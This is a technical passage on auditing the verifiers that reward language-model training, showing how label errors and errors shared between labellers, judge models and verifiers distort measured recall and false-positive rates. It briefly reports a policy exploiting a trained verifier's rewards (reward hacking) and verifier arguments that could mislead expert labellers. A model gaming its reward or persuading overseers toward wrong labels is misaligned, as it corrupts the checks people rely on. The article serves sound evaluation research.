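The factor in brackets depends on the labels and the policy but not on the verifier. In the running example it is 0.893, so the verifier's J of 0.88 appears as 0.786, and any other verifier's J shrinks in the same proportion. If the factor is positive, the verifier with the higher true J also has the higher apparent J, apart from chance variation. Ranking verifiers by precision also gives the same order, as long as the labels accept correct outputs more often than incorrect ones.

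Label errors can reverse the ranking of two verifiers by recall. A verifier that accepts 89 percent of correct outputs and 40 percent of incorrect ones is worse on both rates than the one in the running example. But its apparent recall is slightly higher, at 0.873 against 0.870, because it accepts more of the incorrect outputs that are labelled correct. Label errors can also reverse a close ranking by overall accuracy, unless correct and incorrect outputs are mislabelled at the same rate.

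Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to identify the more accurate of two classifiers on a fixed budget is to label more items once each rather than fewer items several times. This doesn't contradict the earlier advice to label outputs twice, which was for measuring the error rates themselves.

The ranking can be wrong when label errors are concentrated in answer forms that one verifier handles better. Answer form affects verifier accuracy in practice. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a rule-based verifier that judged only 66.95 percent of a set of outputs correctly, mainly because it rejected answers that were algebraically equivalent to the reference but written differently.

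In the running example, 30 of the 60 false negatives match the answer key in a form that the checker doesn't recognise. Suppose a new checker accepts these 30 and otherwise gives the same verdicts, so it corrects 30 errors and adds none. Suppose also that the annotators don't recognise the form either and label all 30 incorrect, but make no other mistakes.

| | Old checker, true | Old checker, apparent | New checker, true | New checker, apparent |
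|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| False-positive rate | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.088 |
| Precision | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.934 |

The audit shows no gain in recall and more than four times as many false positives, so a developer who trusted it would keep the old checker. The labels mark 5 percent of correct outputs as incorrect, as in the earlier calculation. To trust a ranking, the auditor therefore needs to know which outputs are mislabelled as well as how often labels are wrong.

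## Independence of the labels from the verifier

An audit counts an error only when the verifier's verdict differs from the label. If both are wrong about the same output, they agree, and the audit misses the error. The formulas in the previous section assume that this happens no more often than it would by chance.

Suppose the labels in the running example are still wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction, but their errors now fall mainly on outputs the verifier also gets wrong. The labels reject 30 of the 60 correct outputs that the verifier rejects. They accept 6 of the 8 incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, and 14 of the incorrect outputs that it rejects.

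| Output and verdict | Number | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 540 | 540 | 0 |
| Correct, rejected | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Incorrect, accepted | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Incorrect, rejected | 392 | 14 | 378 |
| Total | 1,000 | 590 | 410 |

The verifier accepts 546 of the 590 outputs labelled correct and 2 of the 410 labelled incorrect.

| | True value | Independent label errors | Shared label errors |
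|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| False-positive rate | 0.020 | 0.084 | 0.005 |
| Precision | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.996 |

Label errors that the verifier shares make it look better than it is, whereas independent ones made it look worse. The audit misses 36 of the verifier's 68 real mistakes because the labels contain the same mistakes. It counts 46 errors, of which 32 are real mistakes by the verifier and 14 are mistakes in the labels.

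The accuracy of the labels and the number of outputs labelled correct are the same in both situations, so the auditor can't use either to tell the situations apart. If 30 correct outputs are labelled incorrect and 20 incorrect ones are labelled correct, the apparent false-positive rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.093, depending on which outputs are mislabelled.

An ordinary labelling procedure can produce this pattern. In the running example, annotators who compare every output with the verifier's own answer key will repeat the 36 mistakes that wrong keys cause.

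### How labels come to depend on the verifier

Labels depend on the verifier most directly when its verdict helps decide the label. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. It occurs when doctors decide whether a patient had a disease partly from the result of the test they are evaluating. The earlier code audit had this fault. It labelled a program correct only if the program also passed the original tests, so it found no false negatives.

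The verifier's verdict can also enter the label as a tie-breaker. Suppose two experts each mislabel 5 percent of outputs independently, and the auditor uses the verdict as the label when they disagree. They disagree on 9.5 percent of outputs, so the audit misses 9.5 percent of the verifier's 68 mistakes, or six or seven of them. This bias is small only because the experts rarely disagree. They disagree more often on difficult proofs, which are probably also where the verifier makes most of its mistakes. A third expert can settle the ties instead, which takes 95 more labels in this example.

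Annotators can also adopt the verifier's mistakes if they see its verdict or, when the verifier is a judging model, its explanation. The explanation is probably more dangerous, because someone who would have questioned a step in a proof may let it pass after reading that it "follows from a standard inequality". Hiding the verdict and explanation takes almost no effort, but it also removes help, since an explanation can point to an error that the annotator would have overlooked in ten pages of algebra.

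An auditor can keep some of the benefit of showing annotators the explanation by asking for two labels. The annotator labels the output blind, then reads the explanation and may change the label. Another expert who hasn't seen the explanation reviews the changed labels. This takes more of the annotators' time, but it shows how often the explanation led them to change a label and whether those changes were correct.

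When the labels and the verifier share an answer key, an expert has to solve each problem without the key to make the labels independent. This takes far longer than comparing two answers, but one solution can be used to check every answer the policy gives to the same problem. If the 1,000 outputs in the running example are eight answers to each of 125 problems, the auditor needs 125 solutions. If that is too many, the auditor can have experts solve a random sample of the problems to estimate how often the key is wrong.

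The program that extracts the final answer can cause the same problem as a shared key. If it passes the wrong expression to both the verifier and the annotator, they will agree about an answer that the policy didn't give. Annotators should therefore see the whole output, which slows their work.

A verifier trained or adjusted on the labels will also agree with them too often. Testing it on questions that weren't in its training data rules out memorised labels, but it may still have learned the labeller's habits. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label their audit set and to select about 20,000 training examples for their own small judging model. The two sets had no questions in common. On answers that an answer checker hadn't accepted, the training raised the model's average recall against GPT-4o's labels from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. Some of that gain could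 come from making the same mistakes as GPT-4o.

To avoid this, the audit labels have to come from a different source than the training labels. The auditor has to pay for a second set of labels and keep developers from using them to improve the verifier.

### Errors that different models share

The last source of dependence is a labeller that is itself a language model. Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that a model from another company will make different mistakes from the verifier, or that a vote among several models will cancel out their mistakes.

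Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. The models often got the same pairs wrong, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For k judges with average correlation r, it is

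k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For nine judges and r = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 (90.9 percent) and wrong on 29. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Weighting the votes by accuracy or using the Dawid-Skene model closed at most 11 percent of such gaps.

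These items are a harsh test, because Kohli chose many on which people disagree. The models also overused the label "contradiction", which made up 51 percent of their wrong answers on the items that all nine got wrong, but was the gold label for only 16.5 percent of items. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from a shared reading of the instructions that differs from most people's, which would still hide mistakes in an audit. The effective number was also about 2 on a task closer to reward verification, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

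Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used a similar task of choosing between two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) two prompts. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, which makes the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures the loss of information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

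The results for stronger models matter more for an audit. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each chose correctly in 91 to 93 percent of cases. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Suppose that one of these models is the verifier, another supplies the labels, and each is wrong in 8 percent of cases. The labeller is then wrong in about 62 percent (7.7 × 8) of the cases that the verifier gets wrong, so the audit misses about three in five of the verifier's errors. The measured error rate would still be about 6 percent, which looks reasonable, but only half of the measured errors would be the verifier's. The other half would be cases that the verifier got right and the labeller got wrong.

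Choosing a labeller from another company does little to reduce shared errors. Across all the strong models in the study, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Between strong and open-weight models, it was only 0.07. But labels also have to be accurate, and the open-weight models were wrong in about a third of cases. An open-weight labeller would still miss roughly 45 percent of a strong verifier's errors, mostly by coincidence, and would wrongly dispute about 30 percent of all the verifier's verdicts.

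The measured correlations between judges' errors depend on the gold labels. If a gold label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 4 percent of the benchmark's labels are wrong and two judges each err independently in 4 percent of cases. Their apparent errors would then have a correlation of 0.46, and they would appear to err together 6.5 times as often as expected by chance.

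Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10 percent of the labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran the test on the ten open-weight judges, which make so many errors that a few wrong labels matter little. Wrong labels could still explain part of the 0.56 correlation for the strong models.

The safest labeller for a judging model is one that works differently from it, such as a human expert, a proof checker or a program that computes the answer. Experts are slow and expensive, and proof checkers and programs can label only some outputs.

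### Three audits that use a model as the reference

Several widely cited figures for verifier errors come from audits in which a language model supplied the labels. One is from the paper on TinyV, a small model that rechecks answers rejected by an answer checker. As the first section noted, the paper found that 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

A fair number of scattered label errors would not change this figure much. If the labelling model had accepted every correct answer and 10 percent of the wrong ones, the true share of correct answers among those rejected would still be 32 percent. The true share could also be higher than 38.5 percent, because a correct answer in a form that neither the answer checker nor the labelling model recognised would count as rightly rejected. The finding is therefore good evidence that the checker rejected many correct answers, but weaker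 evidence of how many. To settle the number, people would have to label a sample of the rejected answers without seeing either verdict.

Cai and colleagues use TinyV to estimate the false-negative rate that their forward correction needs. During training, each answer that the rule-based checker rejects has a one-in-ten chance of being sent to TinyV, which they call an appeal. They multiply the number of successful appeals by ten to estimate the number of false negatives. To get the rate, they divide this estimate by the sum of the estimated false negatives and the accepted answers.

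In the running example, about 45 of the 452 rejected outputs would go to appeal. If TinyV judged them perfectly, it would accept 6 on average. The estimated number of false negatives is then 60, and the estimated rate is 60/(60 + 548), or 0.099, compared with the true 0.10.

The small discrepancy is a form of incorporation bias, because the method counts every accepted answer as correct. This does little harm when only 8 of 548 accepted outputs are wrong. But the appeals can't measure the false-positive rate, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. When they needed both the false-positive and false-negative rates for their backward correction, they audited accepted and rejected answers with another judging model, CompassVerifier-3B.

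During the training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV accepted 27.5 percent of the appealed answers. The published appeal rate implies that the rule-based checker had accepted only about 7 percent of all answers. Together, these figures give the rule-based checker an apparent false-negative rate of about 78.5 percent, whereas the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested on mathematics mostly rejected between 5 and 14 percent of correct answers. Either the rule-based checker was unusually strict on the answers it received, or TinyV accepted too many of them.

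Cai and colleagues report that TinyV accepted 93 percent of the correct answers among the appeals and 3 percent of the wrong ones. Adjusting for these errors lowers the estimate only from 0.785 to 0.780. But when they describe this test, they don't say who or what supplied the correct labels. If it was another model, it could make some of the same mistakes as TinyV, and the adjustment wouldn't remove them.

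Their logs contain at least one mistake that TinyV shares with the rule-based checker. The key was 448/15625 and the policy answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal. Both the checker and TinyV rejected the answer, so it was still counted as wrong after the appeal. *Math-Verify* marked the two values as equal. In another logged case, the key was −50 and TinyV accepted an output that ended in a long series of empty answer boxes. *Math-Verify* and the rule-based checker both rejected that output, probably correctly.

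Good training results don't confirm the estimated rate either. With appeals and the forward correction, the model averaged 33.7 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.6 percent when it trained on the checker's rewards alone. But Cai and colleagues also prove that in an idealised version of the method, a fixed error in the estimated false-negative rate doesn't change the expected update, so the correction can work well even if the rate is wrong.

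The audit by Huang and colleagues has the best-documented human check of the three. Two classmates checked GPT-4o's labels, and their kappa with GPT-4o was at least 0.91 on each of five datasets. This agreement supports using GPT-4o to decide whether an ordinary answer matches the key.

This evidence is weaker support for labels that record whether answers are true, because the annotators followed the same instructions as GPT-4o. The prompt contains the question, the key and the extracted answer, along with an instruction that there is no need to answer the question. If a key was wrong, the verifier, GPT-4o and both annotators could all have followed it without anyone noticing.

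The human check also covered a broader range of answers than the comparison it had to support. Huang and colleagues scored the judging models only on answers that *Math-Verify* hadn't accepted, because their training setup sends only those to a judging model. According to GPT-4o's labels, about 17 percent of these answers were correct. If GPT-4o wrongly accepted 3 in every 100 of these answers, more than a sixth of those labelled correct would be wrong. Such errors could easily occur without lowering kappa much in a sample of mostly easier answers.

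They also used GPT-4o as the reference during training. At each checkpoint, they had it judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions and compared its judgments with the verifier's rewards, which revealed that the policy was exploiting the verifier they had trained. Errors shared by GPT-4o and the verifier don't undermine this finding, because they could only have made the gap between the two look smaller. The drop in the policy's benchmark scores also supports it.

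A close match between two graders is harder to interpret, because a policy that had fooled both would also produce one. When another judging model, xVerify-3B-Ia, was used for training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The better evidence that the policy hadn't fooled both is its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, which rose to 21.7 percent and didn't fall again.

### When model labels are worth using

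The main argument for labelling with models is scale. Paying people to judge 1,000 new answers at every checkpoint of every training run would be too expensive. But people could label a small sample to measure the labelling model's error rates, which could then be used to adjust the results.

Choi and colleagues tested how much human work this saves when the aim is to estimate what share of a model's answers is correct. People can label a random sample of answers directly, or they can use the same effort to measure the recall and false-positive rate of a judging model, which then labels everything. If the judge's labels are free and unlimited, the number of human labels needed for direct labelling, divided by the number needed with the judge, is

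q(1 − q)(s − f)² / [q√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − q)√(f(1 − f))]²

Here q is the share of correct answers, s is the judge's recall and f is its false-positive rate. A ratio above 1 means the judge reduces the number of human labels needed. A judge with the same error rates as the running example's verifier would have a ratio of 3.3, so it would cut the human work by more than two thirds.

Real judges did much worse. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, only 6 of 56 combinations of judge and judged model had a ratio above 1, and the best reached 1.45. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but had a ratio of 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human labels as not using it. GPT-5.5 answers about 80 percent of these questions correctly, so a judge can judge most answers correctly by accepting almost all of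 them, even if it hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

An audit of a verifier would need even more human labels, because the auditor has to measure the labelling model's error rates separately on the outputs that the verifier accepted and those that it rejected. In the table at the start of this section, the labels wrongly mark as incorrect none of the correct outputs that the verifier accepts, but half of the correct outputs that it rejects. A single figure of 5 percent does not show this difference, so the auditor has to measure four error rates instead of two. One of the four is the error rate on incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, and the running example has only 8 of these.

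The other argument for using models is that people miss errors when they work alone. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, for example, found errors in a far larger share of the problems than the experts' second review. A rule against using models to check the labels would have left most of those errors in place.

The strength of this argument depends on what the model contributes. An expert can check a specific objection, such as a proof failing at its fourth step or a number for which a formula is wrong, without trusting the model. A bare "correct" includes no such claim to check, and a model that misses the same flaw as the verifier will also output "correct". It therefore makes sense to use models to raise objections and let people decide whether the objections hold.

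People also need to label some outputs on which the verifier and the model agree, because these include all the errors the two share. If a model had supplied the labels in the table above, it would agree with the verifier in rejecting 408 outputs, 30 of which are correct. Experts who accurately labelled a random 50 of the 408 would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one of those 30. Shared false positives are harder to find. The verifier and the model would both accept 546 outputs, only 6 of which are incorrect, and experts would need to label a random sample of about 215 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 6.

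## Relabelling only the disputed cases

A second expert label for every output is expensive, so auditors often collect one label per output, compare it with the verifier's verdict, and have an expert re-examine only the disagreements. In the running example with independent label errors, the expert re-examines about 111 of the 1,000 outputs.

The table shows the results if this expert never makes a mistake.

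| Label errors | Outputs reviewed | Number reviewed | Recall (true 0.900) | False-positive rate (true 0.020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 0 | 0.870 | 0.084 |
| Independent | Apparent false positives | 35 | 0.876 | 0.020 |
| Independent | All disputes | 111 | 0.905 | 0.019 |
| Shared with the verifier | None | 0 | 0.925 | 0.005 |
| Shared with the verifier | All disputes | 46 | 0.948 | 0.005 |

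When label errors are independent, reviewing all the disputes reduces the number of wrong labels from about 50 to 3 or 4. The remaining errors are cases where the label and the verifier made the same mistake, so there was no dispute to review. The method also works when the policy is usually right. When 95 percent of outputs were correct, label errors raised the apparent false-positive rate to 0.46, and reviewing the disputes lowered it to 0.017.

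When the labels share the verifier's mistakes, as in the previous section's table, the review makes the recall estimate less accurate. The expert corrects 14 labels that had wrongly been counted as verifier errors, but never sees the 36 wrong labels that match the verifier's mistakes. Measured recall rises from 0.925 to 0.948, further from the true 0.900.

Reviewing only one kind of dispute corrects only one of the rates. If the expert checks only the apparent false positives, about 20 incorrect outputs remain labelled correct, and the audit still counts their rejection as false negatives. Checking only the apparent false negatives gives an accurate recall of 0.900 but an inaccurate false-positive rate of 0.081. Precision depends only on accepted outputs, so checking the apparent false positives is enough to correct it, and this suited Zhang's study of rewarded MBPP programs.

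### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes it as a widely used technique in which a confirmatory test settles disagreements between a new test and a comparison method. Researchers used it in the 1990s to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia.

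Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the method overestimates both sensitivity and specificity, even when the confirmatory test is perfect. In the running example, the only wrong labels left after a perfect review are those that agree with the verifier. Each one makes a verifier mistake count as correct, so the remaining bias can only favour the verifier.

In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), Hadgu also objected to the method in principle, calling it "unscientific" because the new test helps to determine who has the disease. Subtil and colleagues give a formula for the method that is equivalent to a majority vote among the new test, the first reference and the confirmatory test, so the new test's result helps to set the label used to judge it. They cite a 1998 paper by Miller, subtitled "when two wrongs don't make a right", for the same criticism. The US Food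 and Drug Administration also considers the method inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity.

Defenders had claimed that discrepant analysis gives less biased estimates of specificity than comparison with a laboratory culture, the older reference. Hadgu rejected this, but Subtil and colleagues, who also cite a 2001 defence by Schachter, found cases in which discrepant analysis does come closest to the truth. In one of their examples, the new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and 10 percent of patients have the disease. Each of the two reference tests detects only 60 percent of cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. If all errors are independent, their formulas give these results:

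| Method | Sensitivity (true 0.90) | Specificity (true 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one reference test | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Discrepant analysis | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Avoiding discrepant analysis here would produce a much larger error than using it, although the critics are right about the direction of its bias in sensitivity. Subtil and colleagues note that overestimating a medical test is ethically worse than underestimating it. The same applies to an audit that decides whether a verifier is safe to train on, because an overestimate can lead to a bad verifier being used in training.

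The confirmatory test can also share the new test's weaknesses. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* (2017) examined studies that had used other DNA-based tests to settle disagreements between a new DNA-based test for gut infections and standard methods. The paper warns that these confirmatory tests aren't independent of the new test and would be expected to favour it. They usually supported the new test's result when only that test had found a pathogen, but not when only the standard methods had found one. An auditor who uses one judging model to settle disputes between another judging model and the labels takes a similar risk.

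A sensible compromise is to investigate disputes but keep the original result. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) reports the results of retesting samples on which the panel and its comparison method disagreed, but calculates the panel's performance from the original comparisons. In the running example, an auditor would report a recall of 0.870 before the review and 0.905 after it, along with the number of labels that changed in each direction.

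### Disputes between two verifiers

Auditors can also use disagreements between two verifiers to decide what to label. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compared *Math-Verify* with OpenAI's o3 for grading answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They prompted o3 to decide whether an answer was equivalent to the reference. *Math-Verify* was fragile on these answers and failed, for example, to match −4in with −4ni.

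The researchers sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, to find out which verifier to trust. Each had accepted 100 that the other had rejected. Eight annotators labelled 50 cases each, so every case received two labels. They could choose "Equivalent", "Not Equivalent" or "I don't know". The researchers kept the 168 cases on which both annotators gave the same judgment and named the set Principia VerifyBench. The annotators had marked 75 of these as equivalent and 93 as not equivalent. o3 was right in 158 of the 168 cases (94.05 percent).

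This figure measures o3's accuracy only on the cases where it and *Math-Verify* disagree, not its accuracy in use. Exactly one of the two is right in each case, so *Math-Verify* scores the remaining 5.95 percent. A verifier that is right about almost everything can score 0 on such a set. In the running example, an improved checker differed from the old one on 30 of 1,000 outputs and was right about all 30. The new checker therefore scores 100 percent on the disputed outputs and the old one scores 0, but over all 1,000 outputs they are right 96.2 and 93.2 percent of the time.

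Relabelling only the disputed cases shows how much more accurate one verifier is than the other, but not how accurate either one is. If o3 and Math-Verify disagreed on 10 percent of answers and o3 was right in 94 percent of those disagreements, o3 would be about 9 percentage points more accurate. Their accuracies could be 99 and 90 percent, or 79 and 70 percent, depending on how often both verifiers are wrong about the other 90 percent of answers.

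Even estimating the difference requires the right mix of disputes. The researchers chose equal numbers in each direction, but one direction may be far more common in practice. They also dropped 32 cases on which the annotators disagreed or were unsure, and these were probably harder than average. o3's score on all 200 cases would be between 79 and 95 percent, depending on how many of those 32 it judged correctly.

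These uncertainties don't affect the choice between the two verifiers. Even if o3 was wrong in all 32 dropped cases, and these and its 10 known errors all fell in the same direction, it would still have been right in 58 of the 100 disputes in that direction. So if the remaining labels are right, Aggarwal and colleagues had good reason to use o3 for grading. Their 168 cases are weaker evidence about how accurate o3's rewards would be.

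### Letting a model challenge the labels

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) made the review of disputes a permanent procedure. Its audit set, DeepFact-Bench, contains claims from long research reports written by AI agents. A verifier must decide whether the scientific literature supports each claim, which can take an expert hours.

In the "audit-then-score" protocol, every label has a written rationale. A new verifier judges all the claims and submits evidence wherever its verdict differs from the label. An auditor, either an expert or another model, compares this evidence with the existing rationale and changes the label if the verifier's case is stronger. The researchers then score the verifier against the updated labels.

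To measure whether the labels improved, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. They made 120 of these by introducing an error into a real sentence from a report. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources supported. The experts were doctoral-level specialists working on questions they had proposed in fields where they had published.

| Stage | Accuracy on the hidden claims | Claims needing expert work |
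|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 |
| After the first audit | 80.4% | 361 |
| After the second audit | 85.3% | 247 |
| After the third audit | 90.9% | 182 |

Each audit used a stronger verifier to challenge the labels. The three audits together took 34.5 percent of the experts' total time, and the original labelling took the rest.

The experts scored 60.8 percent on hidden claims that mostly contained a planted error, whereas only 27 percent of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported. They therefore don't necessarily mislabel four in ten ordinary claims. Still, someone who marked every hidden claim "unsupported" would have scored 84 percent. The experts got 87 claims right, so they must have missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, which is a serious weakness. Accuracy alone also isn't enough to tell whether the later gains came from better judgment or partly from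 a greater readiness to reject claims.

The researchers also published a breakdown of the experts' decisions, whose totals match the first audit:

| Before the audit | Number of claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the model right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts didn't simply defer to the model, since they accepted 32 of its 40 correct challenges and rejected 19 of its 23 incorrect ones. Of the 28 errors left after the audit, 16 were on claims that both the experts and the model had got wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared about 15, so this was close to the favourable case in the first table. Planted errors may be misleading here, because experts and models could share more mistakes on claims that nobody altered.

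### When persuasive models move the labels

The protocol relies on experts being able to distinguish a strong argument from one that only sounds strong. In the breakdown above, experts gave up a correct label after reading the model's explanation in 4 of 23 cases, or 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 5 and 39 percent, and a model with more convincing explanations might mislead experts more often.

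Suppose the verifier in the running example submits arguments in the same way. The first labels have independent errors, and the expert sides with the verifier in 17 percent of the disputes where it is wrong but settles all the others correctly. Measured recall is then 0.920 and the measured false-positive rate is 0.015. If the verifier submits arguments on the remaining disputes in two more rounds, with the same success rate, the figures become 0.944 and 0.010, so its false-positive rate appears to have halved even though the verifier has not changed.

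These mistakes accumulate because, once a label has been changed to match the verifier's verdict, it will be challenged again only if a later verifier disagrees with it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that repeated updates could tune the labels to the reasoning style or search habits of the models involved. They plan to have models do most of the future auditing, with experts re-auditing the set whenever updates have changed more than 5 percent of the labels.

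They also tried a stricter rule that changed a label only if both the expert and an auditor model agreed. This raised accuracy on the hidden claims from about 86 to 88 percent in the second audit but lowered it from 90.9 to 90.2 percent in the third. A stricter rule blocks some good corrections as well as bad ones, and it offers little protection if the same arguments also mislead the auditor model.

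A comparison of verifiers may favour one that was used to challenge the labels before being scored against them. The researchers' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4 percent on DeepFact-Bench, and the best competing system scored 69.1 percent. Versions of DeepFact-Eval had been used to challenge the labels in the second and third audits, whereas most of the competing systems never were. The lead is too large for this to be an obvious explanation, but some of it may come from labels that DeepFact-Eval's arguments helped to change.

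The researchers also tested DeepFact-Eval on existing audit sets, where its arguments hadn't influenced the labels. It agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0 percent in Factcheck-Bench. After the researchers reviewed the disagreements, its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7 and 93.0 percent. This review could only raise the score, because nobody looked for mistakes among the labels DeepFact-Eval had agreed with. The original agreement rates are already good evidence that the verifier works on other audit sets.

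### Reviewing some of the agreements

As with labels from a model, the remedy is to send the expert a random sample of the agreements along with the disputes, and to use the results to correct the measured rates. In the running example with shared errors, if the expert reviews a random 100 of the 408 agreed rejections, about 7 of those rejected responses will turn out to be correct. Scaling up to all 408 gives an estimate of 30 hidden false negatives, which lowers measured recall from 0.948 to 0.901, with a standard error of about 0.014. The expert reviews 146 cases in total, 46 disputes and 100 agreements.

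To correct the false-positive rate, an auditor needs a separate sample of the agreed acceptances. This sample has to be larger because shared mistakes are rarer there. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether the verifier accepts wrong answers should therefore spend more of the budget on these outputs.

The auditor should also mix the agreements with the disputes and hide which are which. An expert who knows that every output is in dispute can infer the verifier's verdict from the first label. If the expert needs to see the verifier's argument, the agreed outputs should come with arguments too, so that the expert also tests the verifier's reasoning where nobody had objected to it.

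## Correcting precision and recall for label errors

An auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong can calculate the true rates from the apparent ones, provided the label errors are independent of the verifier's errors. Gart and Buck published formulas for this in 1966, as did Staquet and colleagues in 1981. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues show that the two sets of formulas are equivalent.

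### From observed counts to true ones

The correction treats accepted and rejected outputs separately. In the running example with independent label errors, the verifier accepts 548 outputs, and the labels mark 513.4 of these correct and 34.6 incorrect. Let x be the number of accepted outputs that really are correct and y the number that aren't. The labels accept 95 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, so

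0.95x + 0.05y = 513.4

0.05x + 0.95y = 34.6

Adding the equations gives x + y = 548. Substituting y = 548 − x into the first equation gives 0.90x = 486, so x is 540 and y is 8. The same calculation for the rejected outputs, of which 76.6 are labelled correct and 375.4 incorrect, shows that 60 are actually correct and 392 incorrect. These counts match the original table. Recall is therefore 540/600, or 0.90, instead of the apparent 0.870, and the false-positive rate is 8/400, or 0.02, instead of 0.084.

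In general, if a is again the chance that a label accepts a correct output and b the chance that it accepts an incorrect one, the formulas are

recall = (accepted outputs labelled correct − b × accepted outputs) / (outputs labelled correct − b × all outputs)

false-positive rate = (accepted outputs labelled incorrect − (1 − a) × accepted outputs) / (outputs labelled incorrect − (1 − a) × all outputs)

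Each formula contains only one of the two label error rates, while precision depends on both. An auditor who mainly wants the false-positive rate therefore needs to know how often correct outputs are labelled incorrect, but not how often incorrect outputs are labelled correct.

Such a correction is easy to apply in the wrong direction. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also tested formulas by Brenner, which moved the estimates further from the truth. Sherwin suspects that they misread Brenner's equations, which calculate apparent rates from true ones. Applying those equations to apparent rates would add the distortion a second time. In the running example, this would lower recall from 0.870 to 0.842.

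In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the correction of Gart, Buck and Staquet was accurate when the errors were independent and the reference's error rates were known, even if the reference was worse than the new test. They also applied the correction to a study that had compared a test for precancerous cells with biopsies. An earlier study had estimated the biopsies' sensitivity at 0.74 and specificity at 0.91. With these values, the correction raised the new test's estimated sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89.

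The published 95 percent interval for the corrected value, 0.79 to 0.95, is narrower than the interval before the correction because the researchers treated the corrected value of 0.89 as an ordinary proportion of 62 patients. But the correction divides by a difference, which magnifies chance variation. Accounting for this widens the interval to about 0.69 to 1, even if the biopsies' error rates are exactly right.

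### When the assumed error rate is wrong

The next table applies the formulas to the same 1,000 labels, assuming different label error rates. The true rate is 5 percent in each direction.

| Assumed label error rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.870 | 8.4% | 0.937 |
| 3% | 0.887 | 4.8% | 0.965 |
| 4% | 0.894 | 3.4% | 0.975 |
| 5% | 0.900 | 2.0% | 0.985 |
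| 6% | 0.907 | 0.5% | 0.996 |
| 7% | 0.914 | −1.1% | 1.008 |

Recall hardly changes, but the false-positive rate changes by about 1.5 percentage points for every point of assumed label error. At an assumed label error of 5 percent, the formula subtracts 27.4 expected label errors from 34.6 apparent false positives. The remaining 7.2 is small compared with both numbers, so a small mistake in either changes it a lot. Even so, all the corrected rates in the table are closer to the true 2 percent than the uncorrected 8.4 percent is.

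Chance alone can make the corrected false-positive rate negative, even when the label error rates used in the correction are accurate and the errors are independent. In an audit of 1,000 outputs, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.016, and about one such audit in ten would give a negative rate.

A negative rate, or a precision above 1, means that the labels are inconsistent with the assumptions. If 7 percent of correct outputs were labelled incorrect at random, we would expect at least 38 of the 548 accepted outputs to be labelled incorrect, even if all of them were correct, but fewer than 35 were. The assumed error rate may be too high, the label errors may not be independent of the verifier's, or the shortfall may be due to chance.

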